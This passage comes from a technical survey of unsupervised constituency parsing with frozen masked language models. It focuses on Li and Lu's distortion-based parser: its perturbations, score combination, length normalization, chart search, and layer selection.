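In every case, the program compares a word's vector in the new input with the same word's vector in the original sentence, even if the word has moved. It ignores the masks' vectors.

Decontextualization shows the expected difference most clearly. In "___ a film ___", the article still has its noun, and "film" is still clearly a noun. In "___ watched a ___", the verb is missing its subject and most of its object, and the article is missing its noun. The vectors for "watched" and "a" should therefore move further than those for "a" and "film" do in the first example.

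Li and Lu justify the single mask on each side by assuming that the context of a constituent is usually a structured unit, which one word could replace. Their own example does not quite fit this assumption, because "they watched", the context to the left of "a film", is not a phrase, although "this afternoon" is. The method can still work if the contexts of distituents usually fit the assumption less well, because it only compares spans with each other.

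A mask can stand for a word of any kind, so using one avoids having to choose replacement words, a choice that affects the test's accuracy. Roth and Çano (2021), in *Focused Contrastive Training for Test-based Constituency Analysis*, tried 18 replacements, including "it", "did so" and "this way", and used a trained classifier to judge the resulting sentences. Their best set of four replacements distinguished a constituent from a distituent of the same length in 80.0% of cases, compared with 68.5% for a set from earlier work. Li and Lu describe using a mask as letting the model decide on the replacement, although the program never fills the gap with a word. It reads the surrounding vectors with the mask in place.

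### Combining the scores

A span in the middle of the sentence gets eight scores. Substitution and decontextualization give one each. Each of the two movements divides the sentence into three parts (the words before the span, the span itself and the words after it), and each part gets its own score, which makes six more. The final score is their average:

d = (d_sub + d_dc + d_move) / L

L is the number of scores, and d_move is the sum of the movement scores. A span at the beginning or end of a sentence has words on only one side, so each movement creates two parts instead of three. Such a span has four movement scores and six scores in all. If the program added the scores without dividing by L, spans at the edges would look more like constituents because they had fewer scores.

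Averaging corrects for the number of scores but not for the span's position. "This afternoon" is already at the end of the sentence, so moving it there produces "they watched a film, this afternoon", which only adds a comma. This probably causes little distortion whether or not the span is a phrase, so spans at either edge of the sentence may have an advantage over spans in the middle. In English, that would help with verb phrases at the end of the sentence, but it would also favour false phrases at the beginning, such as "they watched".

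Six of the eight scores come from movement, so movement has the most influence on the average. This matters little, except with RoBERTa-large. When Li and Lu put the three perturbations on the same scale before adding them, the result fell from 49.0 to 48.9 with BERT-base and rose slightly with BERT-large, but fell from 48.8 to 46.3 with RoBERTa-large.

Taking the lowest or highest of the three scores instead of adding them worked much worse. With BERT-base, the lowest score gave 41.6 and the highest 40.7. Using the lowest score means accepting a span as soon as one perturbation leaves the vectors nearly unchanged. Roth and Çano found the opposite for grammaticality judgements, though the difference was small. On 1,672 sentences, the most favourable test was right in 77.0% of cases and the average of all the tests in 75.6%. Their replacements work only for certain types of phrase. For example,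 "it" cannot replace a verb phrase, so a failure with "it" is no evidence that a span isn't a verb phrase. Li and Lu's perturbations are meant to work for every type, so an unfavourable score is more informative.

Scoring spans this way takes more computation than perturbed masking. A 20-word sentence has 189 spans to score, and each needs four changed inputs, or 756 in total, compared with 210 for the impact matrix. The model can process many inputs in parallel, and Li and Lu estimate that BERT-base parses the 1,700 English development sentences in about an hour on one graphics processor.

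### Distortion instead of grammaticality

The closest earlier method is Cao and colleagues' parser, which applies constituency tests more literally. For each span it creates eight new sentences: two by clefting, three by substituting "it", "ones" or "did so", two by movement and one by coordination. A classifier estimates the probability that each new sentence is grammatical, and the span's score is the average of the eight probabilities. The parser chooses the tree whose spans have the highest total score.

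Cao and colleagues trained the classifier to tell real sentences from damaged ones. They made the damaged sentences by shuffling, swapping or dropping words, by dropping or moving whole spans, and by generating text from a simple word-pair model. The resulting parser scored 48.2 on the Penn Treebank. They then refined it by treating its own trees as correct and training the classifier to accept the tests for spans in those trees and reject the tests for all other spans. This raised the average score to 62.8. The tests were essential to the gain, because a randomly initialized parser that scored spans directly, without tests, stayed at about 12 after the same refinement.

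Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier on sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. It agreed with linguists' judgements far better than the first classifier did (a correlation of 0.73 against 0.21), but before refinement its trees scored about 6 points lower. The researchers suggest that a failed constituency test looks more like a scrambled sentence than like the subtle errors that linguists discuss.

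Li and Lu's method needs no classifier, and distortion can also detect changes that a grammaticality test misses. Replacing "watched a" with one word in the example sentence can produce "they will film this afternoon", which is grammatical, so a grammaticality test could accept "watched a" as a constituent. But "film" has changed from a noun to a verb, so its vector has probably moved a long way. In the false positive "stock it", "stock" also changes from a noun to a verb. Cao and colleagues suggested that checking whether the meaning survives could prevent such errors, and distortion is a rough way to do that.

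A real phrase can also fail the test. English rarely allows a noun phrase to move to the front or end of a sentence without other changes, and the classifier accepted only about 5% of noun phrases after either movement. Li and Lu used movement scores alone to build trees with RoBERTa-base, and those trees contained 52% of noun phrases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from judging each span separately and the second from complete trees. Still, they illustrate an advantage of measuring distortion, which is that the sentence can be awkward after a phrase moves. "A film, they watched, this afternoon" only has to disturb the vectors less than "watched a, they, film this afternoon" does.

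Without refinement, the two methods are about equally accurate. With RoBERTa-base, Li and Lu's parser scores 46.7 and the classifier method scores 48.2. Li and Lu point out that their best result, 49.0, exceeds 48.2, but they obtained it with BERT-base. Their parser reaches similar accuracy without training on five million sentences. Neither method produces a grammar. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) groups them as parsers that use a pretrained model's knowledge without necessarily learning reusable phrase categories and the probabilities of the rules that combine them.

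### What each perturbation contributes

Li and Lu built trees from each perturbation alone and then from each pair, leaving out one perturbation at a time. These are the S-F1 scores on the Penn Treebank test set:

| Perturbations used | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution only | 25.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.7 |
| Decontextualization only | 37.6 | 39.7 | 33.8 | 32.5 |
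| Movement only | 40.6 | 39.1 | 43.5 | 45.9 |
| All except substitution | 47.2 | 45.3 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| All except decontextualization | 44.2 | 42.0 | 44.4 | 46.8 |
| All except movement | 40.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| All three | 49.0 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 48.8 |

Movement is the only perturbation that beats right-branching trees (39.8) by itself, and it does so with every model except BERT-large. Leaving it out lowers BERT-base's score by 8.1 points and RoBERTa-large's by 8.6. One likely reason for its strength is that it measures how far both the span and the surrounding words move, which covers much of what the other two perturbations measure. BERT-large's score instead drops most without decontextualization. Li and Lu note that this model behaves differently from the others in several of their tests, but they do not explain why.

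Substitution alone scores only 25.4 with BERT-base, compared with about 18 for random trees. Yet adding it to the other two raises every model's score by between 1.8 and 2.9 points, so it must provide some information that the others lack.

The perturbations also find different kinds of phrases. The next table gives label recall with BERT-base, in percent:

| Phrase type | Substitution | Decontextualization | Movement | All three |
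|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 28.7 | 49.9 | 46.5 | 65 |
| Prepositional phrase | 34.8 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 74 |
| Adverb phrase | 43.3 | 35.7 | 54.2 | 64 |
| Adjective phrase | 30.3 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 46 |
| Subordinate clause | 36.3 | 33.2 | 44.8 | 49 |
| Verb phrase | 18.6 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 39 |

Substitution is best at finding adverb phrases and subordinate clauses, decontextualization at finding noun and prepositional phrases, and movement at finding prepositional and adverb phrases. Combining the three perturbations helps most where their evidence is complementary. It raises recall for noun phrases to 65%, 15 points above the best single perturbation, but hardly improves recall for verb phrases over movement alone.

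Li and Lu explain the results for substitution by saying that a single word can usually replace an adverb phrase, a prepositional phrase or a subordinate clause without changing the meaning of the surrounding text. By that reasoning, substitution should also be good at finding noun phrases, since "it" can replace many of them. But substitution finds only 28.7% of noun phrases, hardly more than the 25% in right-branching trees. The verb may be responsible. "They watched ___ this afternoon" is grammatical, but it no longer shows whether they watched a film, a match or the children. If the vector for "watched" contains information about its object, hiding the noun phrase will change that vector even though the phrase is a constituent.

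Whether movement helps also depends on the language. On the German development sentences, leaving it out raised the score from 43.9 to 45.7. Li and Lu attribute this to the importance of word order for meaning in German, which they contrast with a more flexible order in English. This is doubtful, because German marks case and generally allows phrases to change places more freely than English does. A more likely cause is that the verb comes second in a German main clause. When a phrase moves to the front, the subject has to move behind the verb. The parser leaves the subject before the verb, so moving even a real phrase would damage the sentence.

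### Phrases and independence from context

Li and Lu say their recall is high for noun, prepositional and adverb phrases because the meaning of these phrases is usually independent of the context. A low distortion score might therefore mean that the span is a phrase, or only that its words can be understood without the rest of the sentence, which is true of many phrases but not all.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the two properties to occur together. If the meaning of a sentence is built from the meanings of its phrases, each phrase must have a meaning that does not depend on anything outside it. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a parser in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*. They compute two vectors for each span, one from the full sentence and one with the span's words prevented from attending to anything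 outside the span. The distance between the vectors is the span's score, and the parser looks for the tree whose spans have the lowest total score. They proved that this total is an upper limit on the error of the best tree-structured approximation to the network. The method closely resembles decontextualization, but it blocks attention instead of using masks.

Experiments by Murty and colleagues show that a masked language model can have spans that are relatively independent of their context without those spans forming the correct tree. They first trained small networks on three datasets to turn an input into a logical form or another output. On two of the datasets, the trees came closer to the correct ones as training went on. They then trained five networks on masked-word prediction instead, and the trees did not become more accurate in any of them. These networks had at most six layers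 and little training data, which may explain the failure. BERT does better, but with decontextualization alone its trees still score below right-branching ones.

In ordinary language, too, a span can have one of the two properties without the other. "The other one" is a noun phrase, but its meaning depends entirely on what came before. Murty and colleagues list pronouns, idioms and ambiguous words among the cases where meaning depends on context. Conversely, "stock market" has a clear meaning of its own in "stock market analysts", but the Penn Treebank usually leaves such noun phrases undivided, so it does not mark "stock market" as a constituent.

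Several results suggest that independence from context accounts for much of the score. Verb phrases are constituents just as noun phrases are, but they depend on their subjects, and the parser finds only 39% of them. Substitution, which measures only the surrounding words, is the weakest perturbation, while decontextualization, which measures only the span, does considerably better with every model. Length explains some of the low recall of verb phrases, but probably not all of it. Alleman and colleagues found that swapping verb phrases caused more distortion than swapping noun phrases in BERT's middle layers, even after they controlled for the number of words.

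*Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences* (Chen, 2024) reports a similar gap with a method that does not measure distortion. The method identifies constituents by looking for word sequences that recur across sentences describing the same event with the same participants. In several languages, phrases that refer to participants recurred more often than phrases of equal length that refer to events. Verb phrases may therefore be harder to recognize as units because of how languages express events, whatever model a parser uses.

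Independence from context does not explain everything. Swapping two adjacent words causes more distortion when it breaks more phrase boundaries, and most of this difference remains after controlling for co-occurrence. Li and Lu also found that constituents normally have lower distortion than distituents of the same length, in English and the eight other languages. However, their graphs show only the 30th to 70th percentiles, which hides how much the two groups overlap. They also did not compare constituents and distituents whose meanings depend equally on context, a comparison that would separate the two explanations.

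Nonsense sentences offer another way to separate the effects of self-contained meaning and phrase structure. In the word-deletion experiments of *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, ChatGPT still removed whole constituents far more often than chance from sentences that were grammatical but made no sense. With ambiguous sentences, it slightly favoured the grouping that gave the less plausible meaning. ChatGPT is a different kind of model from BERT, so these results do not settle what distortion measures in BERT, but the same sentences could be used to test a distortion parser. If the parser's scores depend mainly on self-contained meaning, its accuracy should fall sharply on nonsense sentences, and if they depend on phrase structure, it should keep most of its accuracy.

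## Turning span scores into one tree

Distortion gives every span a score, but the spans with the lowest scores do not always fit into one tree. In "the dog chased cats", for example, no tree can contain both "the dog" and "dog chased cats", because they overlap and neither contains the other. A parser therefore has to compare complete trees. Li and Lu add up the scores of all the spans in a tree and choose the tree with the lowest total.

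This method is adapted from supervised parsing. Stern, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *A Minimal Span-Based Neural Constituency Parser*, trained a network on treebank trees to score each span separately, and chose the tree with the highest total of span and label scores. Their parser reached an F1 of 91.8 on the Penn Treebank, so adding up separate span scores works well if the scores are good.

Cao and colleagues do the same with estimated probabilities. If each score is the probability that a span is a constituent, the total is the expected number of constituents in the tree. The parser can accept an unlikely span that fits together with several likely ones, so one misjudged span need not ruin the tree. Distortion scores, however, are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on span length.

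### Why raw distortions cannot be added up

Li and Lu found that long spans generally have lower distortion than short ones, whether or not they are phrases. They explain that perturbing a long span disturbs less information. This is clearest with decontextualization. In "they watched a film this afternoon", the span "a film" loses four words of context, while "they watched a film this" loses only one. Movement can have a similar effect, since moving "they watched a film this" to the end gives "afternoon, they watched a film this", which is the same as moving one word to the front. Substitution should have the opposite effect, because replacing a longer span hides more of the sentence, but it has little weight in the average.

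Every binary tree over n words has n − 2 spans that are longer than one word and shorter than the sentence, so a tree can lower its total distortion by having longer spans but not by having fewer. Spans are longest in trees that split off one word at a time from either end, as right-branching and left-branching trees do. A result in *Metaconcepts of rooted tree balance* (Fischer, Hamann and Wicke, 2025), a mathematical study of tree shapes used in evolutionary biology, implies that these trees always have the lowest total if a span's distortion depends only on its length and falls as the length increases. A parser that added up raw distortions would therefore tend to split off one word at a time, whatever the sentence.

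The following distortions for "the dog chased cats" are invented to illustrate the problem:

| Span | Constituent? | Distortion | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog | yes | 3 | 0.30 |
| dog chased | no | 8 | 0.81 |
| chased cats | yes | 5 | 0.51 |
| the dog chased | no | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| dog chased cats | no | 4 | 0.66 |

Among the two-word spans, the two constituents have the lowest distortion, as they should. But both three-word spans have lower distortion than "chased cats", although neither is a phrase. The sentence has five possible binary trees:

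| Tree | Total of raw distortions | Total of normalized scores |
|---|---|---|
| (the (dog (chased cats))) | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1.17 |
| (the ((dog chased) cats)) | 4 + 8 = 12 | 1.47 |
| ((the dog) (chased cats)) | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0.81 |
| ((the (dog chased)) cats) | 4.5 + 8 = 12.5 | 1.56 |
| (((the dog) chased) cats) | 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 | 1.05 |

The totals leave out single words and the whole sentence because every tree contains them, so they cannot affect the choice. With raw distortions, the last tree wins with a total of 7.5, while the correct tree, ((the dog) (chased cats)), has a total of 8. The last tree wins because it contains the longer span "the dog chased" instead of "chased cats".

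### Normalizing by length

Li and Lu correct for length by comparing each span only with the other spans of the same length in the same sentence. They divide its distortion by the square root of the sum of the squared distortions at that length:

d̂(i, j) = d(i, j) / √( Σ d(i′, j′)² ), summed over all spans with as many words as (i, j)

For the two-word spans in the example, the divisor is √(3² + 8² + 5²) = 9.90. For the three-word spans, it is √(4.5² + 4²) = 6.02. After division, "the dog chased" has a higher score than "chased cats", and the correct tree has the lowest total, 0.81, compared with 1.05 for the tree that won before.

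A normalized score shows whether a span was disturbed less than others of its length, but it cannot show that none of them is a phrase. In the example, both three-word spans are distituents, yet "dog chased cats" gets a better score than "dog chased" because it was disturbed less than the only other three-word span. The parser can avoid both three-word spans here because another tree has a lower total.

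### Finding the best tree

With five trees, a program can calculate every total. A 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion trees, so Li and Lu use chart parsing, which finds the lowest total without listing every tree. This works because the best way to divide a span does not depend on the rest of the sentence. Once the program has found the best subtree for "the dog chased", it can reuse it in every larger tree that contains that span.

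The program fills in a table, or chart, from the shortest spans to the longest. For a span from word i to word j, it tries every split point k and keeps the best:

s*(i, j) = d̂(i, j) + min over k of [ s*(i, k) + s*(k + 1, j) ]

Here s*(i, j) is the lowest total for any subtree over the span. Single words have a total of 0. For the example sentence, the chart looks like this:

| Span | Best split | Lowest total |
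|---|---|---|
| the dog | the / dog | 0.30 |
| dog chased | dog / chased | 0.81 |
| chased cats | chased / cats | 0.51 |
| the dog chased | the dog / chased | 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05 |
| dog chased cats | dog / chased cats | 0.66 + 0.51 = 1.17 |
| the dog chased cats | the dog / chased cats | 0.30 + 0.51 = 0.81 |

The program then reads the tree from the top down, a step called backtracking. The best split for the whole sentence comes after "dog", and the chart already holds the best split for each of the two parts.

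The program checks (n³ − n)/6 combinations of a span and a split point, which is 10 for this sentence and 1,330 for a 20-word sentence. The number grows with the cube of the sentence length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight.

A greedy parser could choose each split using only the normalized scores of the two parts it creates. In this example, it would first split off "the", because "dog chased cats" scores 0.66, lower than the combined 0.81 for "the dog" and "chased cats". It would then have to split "dog chased cats", ending with the right-branching tree and a total of 1.17. The chart avoids this mistake because it includes the scores from later splits.

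Stern and colleagues found that a greedy version of their parser was as accurate as the exact one. But they had trained the greedy version to make each split correctly on its own, and a frozen model has had no such training. Exact search also makes errors easier to interpret, because it always finds the tree with the lowest total score. Any mistake must therefore come from the scores or from the way they are combined.

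### A preference for balanced trees

Length normalization has a side effect that Li and Lu do not discuss, but that can be inferred from their formula. Suppose that all spans of the same length have the same distortion, so that the scores contain no information about phrases. A sentence of n words has n − m + 1 spans of m words, and each of them gets a normalized score of

1 / √(n − m + 1)

There are fewer long spans than short ones, so each long span carries a larger penalty. In a 20-word sentence, the penalty is 0.23 for a two-word span, 0.30 for a ten-word span and 0.71 for a 19-word span. Fischer and colleagues prove that whenever the penalty rises faster and faster with length, as it does here, the binary tree with the lowest total penalty is the maximally balanced one, which divides every span as evenly as possible. Trees that split off one word at a time have the highest total. For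 20 words, the total is 4.38 for the balanced tree and 6.37 for the right-branching tree.

Real distortions vary, which lowers the average normalized score at each length. But if they vary to a similar degree at every length, long spans keep the same relative disadvantage. Normalization therefore replaces one preference about tree shape with another. The new preference is the same for a sentence and its mirror image, so it does not favour right-branching trees over left-branching ones, unlike the parsing rules that Dyer and colleagues and Li and colleagues criticized.

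This preference for balanced trees cannot explain why the parser beats the right-branching baseline in English. Balanced trees score only 18.5 on the Penn Treebank, less than half the right-branching score, so the preference should lower the parser's score.

However, it could make long verb phrases harder to find. If a 20-word sentence starts with a one-word subject, the verb phrase is usually the other 19 words. The only other span of that length is the first 19 words, and the squares of the two normalized scores add up to 1. To score as low as a typical two-word span, the verb phrase must have less than a quarter of its competitor's distortion. Distortion is a squared distance, so the verb phrase's vectors must move less than about half as far as the competitor's. This may be one reason the parser finds only 39% of verb phrases.

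Some evidence suggests that the damage is limited. The difference in cost between balanced and right-branching trees grows with sentence length, from 11% for four words to 45% for 20, so a harmful preference should lower accuracy most on long sentences. Shayegh, Cao and colleagues reran the parser in *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (2023) and found that its accuracy was notably robust to sentence length. The preference could still lower accuracy on verb phrases, since other types of phrase could make up for it.

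The program could easily remove this preference by dividing by the square root of the mean of the squared distortions instead of their sum. Equal distortions would then give every span a score of 1 and every tree the same total. In the worked example, the correct tree would still have the lowest total, 1.40, but the runner-up's total of 1.58 would be 13% higher instead of 30%. Li and Lu's comparisons do not include this version, so its effect on real sentences is unknown.

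### Other ways to combine the scores

Li and Lu tested several other choices. Their standard method combines each span's perturbation scores and then normalizes the result. Some alternatives normalize the scores from each perturbation first and then take their sum, minimum or maximum. A final version keeps the standard order but uses the plain distance instead of the squared distance. The table gives S-F1 on the test sets, with multilingual BERT for every language except English.

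| Model or language | Standard | Plain distance | Normalize, then sum | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (English) | 49.0 | 47.6 | 48.9 | 40.7 | 41.6 |
| BERT-large (English) | 48.2 | 46.5 | 48.9 | 41.7 | 43.1 |
| RoBERTa-base (English) | 46.7 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 41.3 | 37.0 |
| RoBERTa-large (English) | 48.8 | 47.5 | 46.3 | 39.7 | 38.6 |
| Basque | 44.0 | 45.1 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
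| French | 48.7 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 42.6 | 35.9 |
| German | 40.8 | 40.3 | 45.8 | 42.4 | 35.0 |
| Hebrew | 50.4 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 43.2 | 37.3 |
| Hungarian | 39.1 | 38.1 | 41.9 | 37.9 | 30.6 |
| Korean | 43.7 | 41.6 | 44.8 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| Polish | 53.3 | 53.8 | 52.0 | 45.2 | 44.9 |
| Swedish | 46.3 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| Average of the eight languages | 45.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 37.2 |

The minimum and the maximum both make a span's score depend on a single perturbation, and both score well below the standard method almost everywhere except in German, where the maximum scores 1.6 points higher. The sum works better because it uses the size of every distortion. Roth and Çano found that the size of the scores also matters for grammaticality judgements. When they only counted how many tests favoured one span over another, they identified the constituent in about 71% of cases, compared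 with 75.6% when they averaged the scores.

Normalizing before adding makes little difference in most cases, but it raises the German score by 5 points. Without German, both methods average 46.5. German probably gains because normalizing first gives each perturbation equal weight, which reduces the influence of movement, the perturbation that lowers the German score. The same explanation fits RoBERTa-large, which does best with movement and loses 2.5 points when movement's weight falls, and BERT-large, which relies less on movement and gains 0.7. It fits RoBERTa-base less well, because movement is also by far the best single perturbation for that model, yet the model's score falls by only 0.2.

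Squaring the distances exaggerates the differences between spans. If the vectors for one of two spans move twice as far as those for the other, the normalized scores are 0.45 and 0.89 with plain distances, but 0.24 and 0.97 with squared ones. Squaring improves the results for all four English models, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. In the other languages, it helps in four cases and hurts in four. Li and Lu chose squaring after preliminary experiments on the Penn Treebank, so they used gold trees to choose this setting as well as the layer. The gain from squaring is still too small to account for the parser's lead of 7 to 9 points over right-branching trees.

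### The whole procedure and its cost

In the following pseudocode, the distortion of a group of words is the average squared distance that their vectors move from their positions in H.

```
input: words w[1..n], a frozen model, a layer

H = vectors of w[1..n] at the chosen layer

# 1. Score every span
for each span (i, j) of 2 to n-1 words:
    scores = empty list

    replace the span with one mask and run the model
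    add the distortion of the words outside the span to scores

    replace the words on each side of the span with one mask
    run the model
    add the distortion of the words in the span to scores

    for each destination in (front, end):
        move the span there, put commas between the parts
        run the model
        for each non-empty part (before, span, after):
            add the distortion of that part to scores

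    d[i, j] = average of scores

# 2. Normalize by length
for m = 2 to n-1:
    z = square root of the sum of d[i, j]^2 over spans of m words
    for each span (i, j) of m words:
        cost[i, j] = d[i, j] / z
cost[1, n] = 0

# 3. Fill in the chart
for i = 1 to n:
    best[i, i] = 0
for m = 2 to n:
    for i = 1 to n-m+1:
        j = i+m-1
        k = split point from i to j-1 with the lowest
            best[i, k] + best[k+1, j]
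        split[i, j] = k
        best[i, j] = cost[i, j] + best[i, k] + best[k+1, j]

# 4. Read off the tree
function tree(i, j):
    if i = j: return w[i]
    k = split[i, j]
    return ( tree(i, k), tree(k+1, j) )

output: tree(1, n)
```

Li and Lu (2023) released a simple version of their code that parses one sentence at a time and a faster version that processes sentences in batches. The faster version has a separate script for each perturbation, followed by one for normalization and one that builds and evaluates the trees. Because the scripts save the scores, researchers can combine them differently without rerunning the language model.

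Scoring the spans takes almost all of the running time. The longest sentence in the English test set has 58 words and needs more than 6,600 runs of the model, compared with about 750 for a sentence of 20 words. The number of spans and the work of computing attention in each run both grow with the square of the sentence length, so the total work of scoring grows with the fourth power. This is faster than the growth of the search for the best tree, although a graphics processor can do much of the scoring in parallel.

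For a distortion parser, the difference in running time between chart parsing and greedy splitting is negligible, although Kim, Li and Lee warn that chart parsing takes much more computation. Li and Lu's estimate of an hour for the English development sentences works out at about 2.1 seconds each. Shayegh and colleagues measured an average of 1.9 seconds per sentence over 100 test sentences with a graphics processor, and 11.1 seconds without one. Their own parser combines the trees of several others using the same kind of chart search, and that search took only 6 milliseconds.

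The distortion parser is faster than the method of Cao and colleagues, which took 4.3 seconds per sentence with a graphics processor and 59.5 without one. It is much slower than some parsers that learn from raw text, such as DIORA, which took 0.03 seconds per sentence once trained. Using a frozen model avoids training a parser but requires running a large language model hundreds of times for each new sentence.

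## Choosing the model and the layer

Each of those runs produces a vector for every word at every layer, so the 756 changed inputs for a 20-word sentence are enough to score its spans at all 12 layers of a base model or all 24 layers of a large one. Li and Lu build a separate set of trees from each layer, compute each set's S-F1 on the development sentences, and use the best layer for the test. The extra distance calculations and chart searches add little time. The layer is the only setting that Li and Lu choose separately for each model.

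### The best layers

The table lists the layer that produced the best trees with each method. This is a layer of hidden representations for MART and the distortion parser, and a layer of attention weights for syntactic distance.

| Method | BERT-base (12 layers) | BERT-large (24) | RoBERTa-base (12) | RoBERTa-large (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 10 | 15 | 11 | 21 |
| MART | 12 | 16 | 12 | 24 |
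| Syntactic distance | 9 | 17 | 9 | 14 |
| Syntactic distance with right-branching preference | 9 | 17 | 8 | 12 |

The two methods that use hidden representations work best in the top fifth of the model's layers, except in BERT-large, where they do best about two thirds of the way up. In the other three models, MART works best at the last layer. One likely reason is that MART compares vectors at a masked position, where the model uses the last layer's vector to predict the masked word, whereas the distortion parser compares the vectors of visible words.

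Attention gives its best trees between half and three quarters of the way up in all four models. Its best layer is below the best layer for distortion, except again in BERT-large, where it is above. Information about phrases could well appear in attention first, because a layer's vectors contain the results of the attention in that layer and all the layers below it.

With multilingual BERT, which has 12 layers, layer 11 was best for Basque, French, German and Korean, and layer 10 for Hebrew, Hungarian, Polish and Swedish. The split does not follow language families, since German and Swedish are closely related but had different best layers.

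### How accuracy changes with depth

In Li and Lu's graphs, accuracy generally rises with depth and levels off or falls slightly in the last few layers. It drops clearly in the upper layers of BERT-large, but not in those of the RoBERTa models.

For syntactic distance, Kim and colleagues found the best results mostly in the middle layers, as they did with their trained probe. On the shorter MNLI sentences, the first layer was sometimes best. GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right, was an exception, and its scores fell with depth.

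Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, averaged the scores of all 12 heads in each layer instead of taking the best setting. The upper layers did best in BERT-base and the middle layers in RoBERTa-base. Much of these scores comes from the parser's preference for right-branching trees. Right-branching trees alone scored 39.5, while the best single head reached 39.5 in BERT and 39.6 in RoBERTa.

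Luo also fine-tuned both models on four tasks. Fine-tuning hardly changed the lower layers. In the upper layers, training a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another raised the average score, while training it to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing lowered it. The best layer of a frozen model may therefore not be the best layer after fine-tuning.

Li and Lu suggest that distortion works best in later layers because it measures changes in meaning, and later layers probably contain more information about meaning. This does not explain why the last layer isn't the best. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) also provide evidence against it in *All Bark and No Bite*, which compares the similarity of word vectors with people's ratings of word similarity. After they corrected for differences in scale between dimensions, the later layers matched the ratings about as well as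 the middle ones, or slightly better. However, they averaged each word's vectors over hundreds of sentences, so their test covers the general meaning of words, not their meaning in a particular sentence.

A better explanation may be that later layers combine information from more of the sentence, as Alleman and colleagues' block-shuffling experiment suggested. A long phrase can affect a word's vector only at a layer where that vector depends on the whole phrase.

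Li and Lu suspect that the drop in BERT-large occurs because the model had too little training for its size, which left its deeper layers noisy. RoBERTa-large has the same number of layers, was trained on ten times as much text and shows no drop. But its training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the amount of training. A direct test would be to train BERT-large for longer, changing nothing else, and see whether the drop disappears.

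### A few very large dimensions

The way distortion is measured could also cause the drop. Distortion is the sum of the squared changes in a vector's dimensions, so a dimension with unusually large values can outweigh hundreds of others. If 767 of BERT-base's 768 dimensions each change by 0.1 and the remaining one changes by 3, the 767 small changes contribute 7.67 to the total and the large one contributes 9.

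Timkey and van Schijndel found such dimensions, which they call rogue dimensions, in all four models they studied: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension has an average value of 180, while the others average close to zero. They measured how much these dimensions influence Euclidean distance by computing the distances between random pairs of words with and without the highest-variance dimension. The table shows how much of the variation in the original distances the remaining dimensions of BERT-base could account for.

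| BERT-base layer | Variation explained without the largest dimension |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 97–99% |
| 9 | 93% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 11 | 43% |
| 12 | 99% |

A single dimension accounts for more than half of the variation in layer 11 but has negligible influence in layer 12. Comparing layers 10, 11 and 12 therefore also means comparing three differently weighted measures of distance. Multiplying every vector in a layer by ten would multiply every distortion by a hundred, and length normalization would cancel this out, but it cannot correct for one dimension being much larger than the others.

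The distortion parser does best at layer 10 of BERT-base despite the rogue dimension, so that dimension does not prevent good trees. It might still lower the score of layer 11, which could be the better layer if all dimensions counted equally. Alternatively, the rogue dimension might respond to broken phrases and so help the parser.

Its effect on distortion may also be smaller than it appears from the table. Timkey and van Schijndel compared different words, while the distortion parser compares a word with itself in a changed sentence. They also found that rogue dimensions are especially sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the input. Both may matter less here, because Li and Lu remove punctuation from the sentences and leave out the vectors of the commas they add, and BERT's input normally starts with a special marker instead of a word.

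Deleting rogue dimensions could remove information that BERT uses. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few outlier dimensions seriously disrupts BERT, even though this changes less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters. It found this effect in six models of the BERT family and traced it to unusually large scaling factors and biases in the same dimensions throughout the model. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the dimensions that dominate similarity hardly affected the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, but that the mismatch between a dimension's influence on similarity and its influence on predictions was less drastic in BERT.

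Standardization, the z-scoring that Alleman and colleagues used, keeps every dimension but puts them all on the same scale. Subtracting one vector from another cancels the means, so for distortion only the division by the standard deviation matters:

d = (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ ((hₜₖ − h̃ₜₖ) / σₖ)²

Here hₜₖ is the value of dimension k for word t in the original sentence, h̃ₜₖ is its value in the changed sentence, and σₖ is the dimension's standard deviation in that layer. Estimating σₖ requires raw text but no gold trees.

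Repeating the layer sweep with this formula would test the geometric explanation. If the drop in BERT-large disappeared, its upper layers would contain usable information about phrases that the raw distances had hidden. If the drop remained, insufficient training would become a more likely explanation. Timkey and van Schijndel saw a similar drop disappear with word meaning, where the later layers seemed much worse than the middle ones until standardization removed the difference. They did not study BERT-large, and Li and Lu did not standardize, so the cause of the drop is still unknown.

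Two other results suggest how much standardization might change in BERT-base. With standardized vectors, Alleman and colleagues found that sensitivity to phrase boundaries kept growing up to layer 12. This fits the idea that layer 12 is more useful than raw distances indicate, though they measured an average effect, not tree accuracy. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared cosine-similarity rankings for noun compounds before and after standardization. For English BERT, the rank correlation was 0.96 in natural sentences and 0.89 in neutral ones, so most of the order stayed the same. For LLaMA2, a left-to-right model, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.65. If distortions behave like these similarities, standardization would change some of BERT's trees but preserve most of the span ranking.

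### One layer or many attention heads

The distortion parser reads one layer. Methods based on attention have gained most from combining evidence across layers. Kim, Li and Lee introduced a simple way of doing this, which they call a top-K ensemble:

1. Build trees for the development sentences with each attention head separately.
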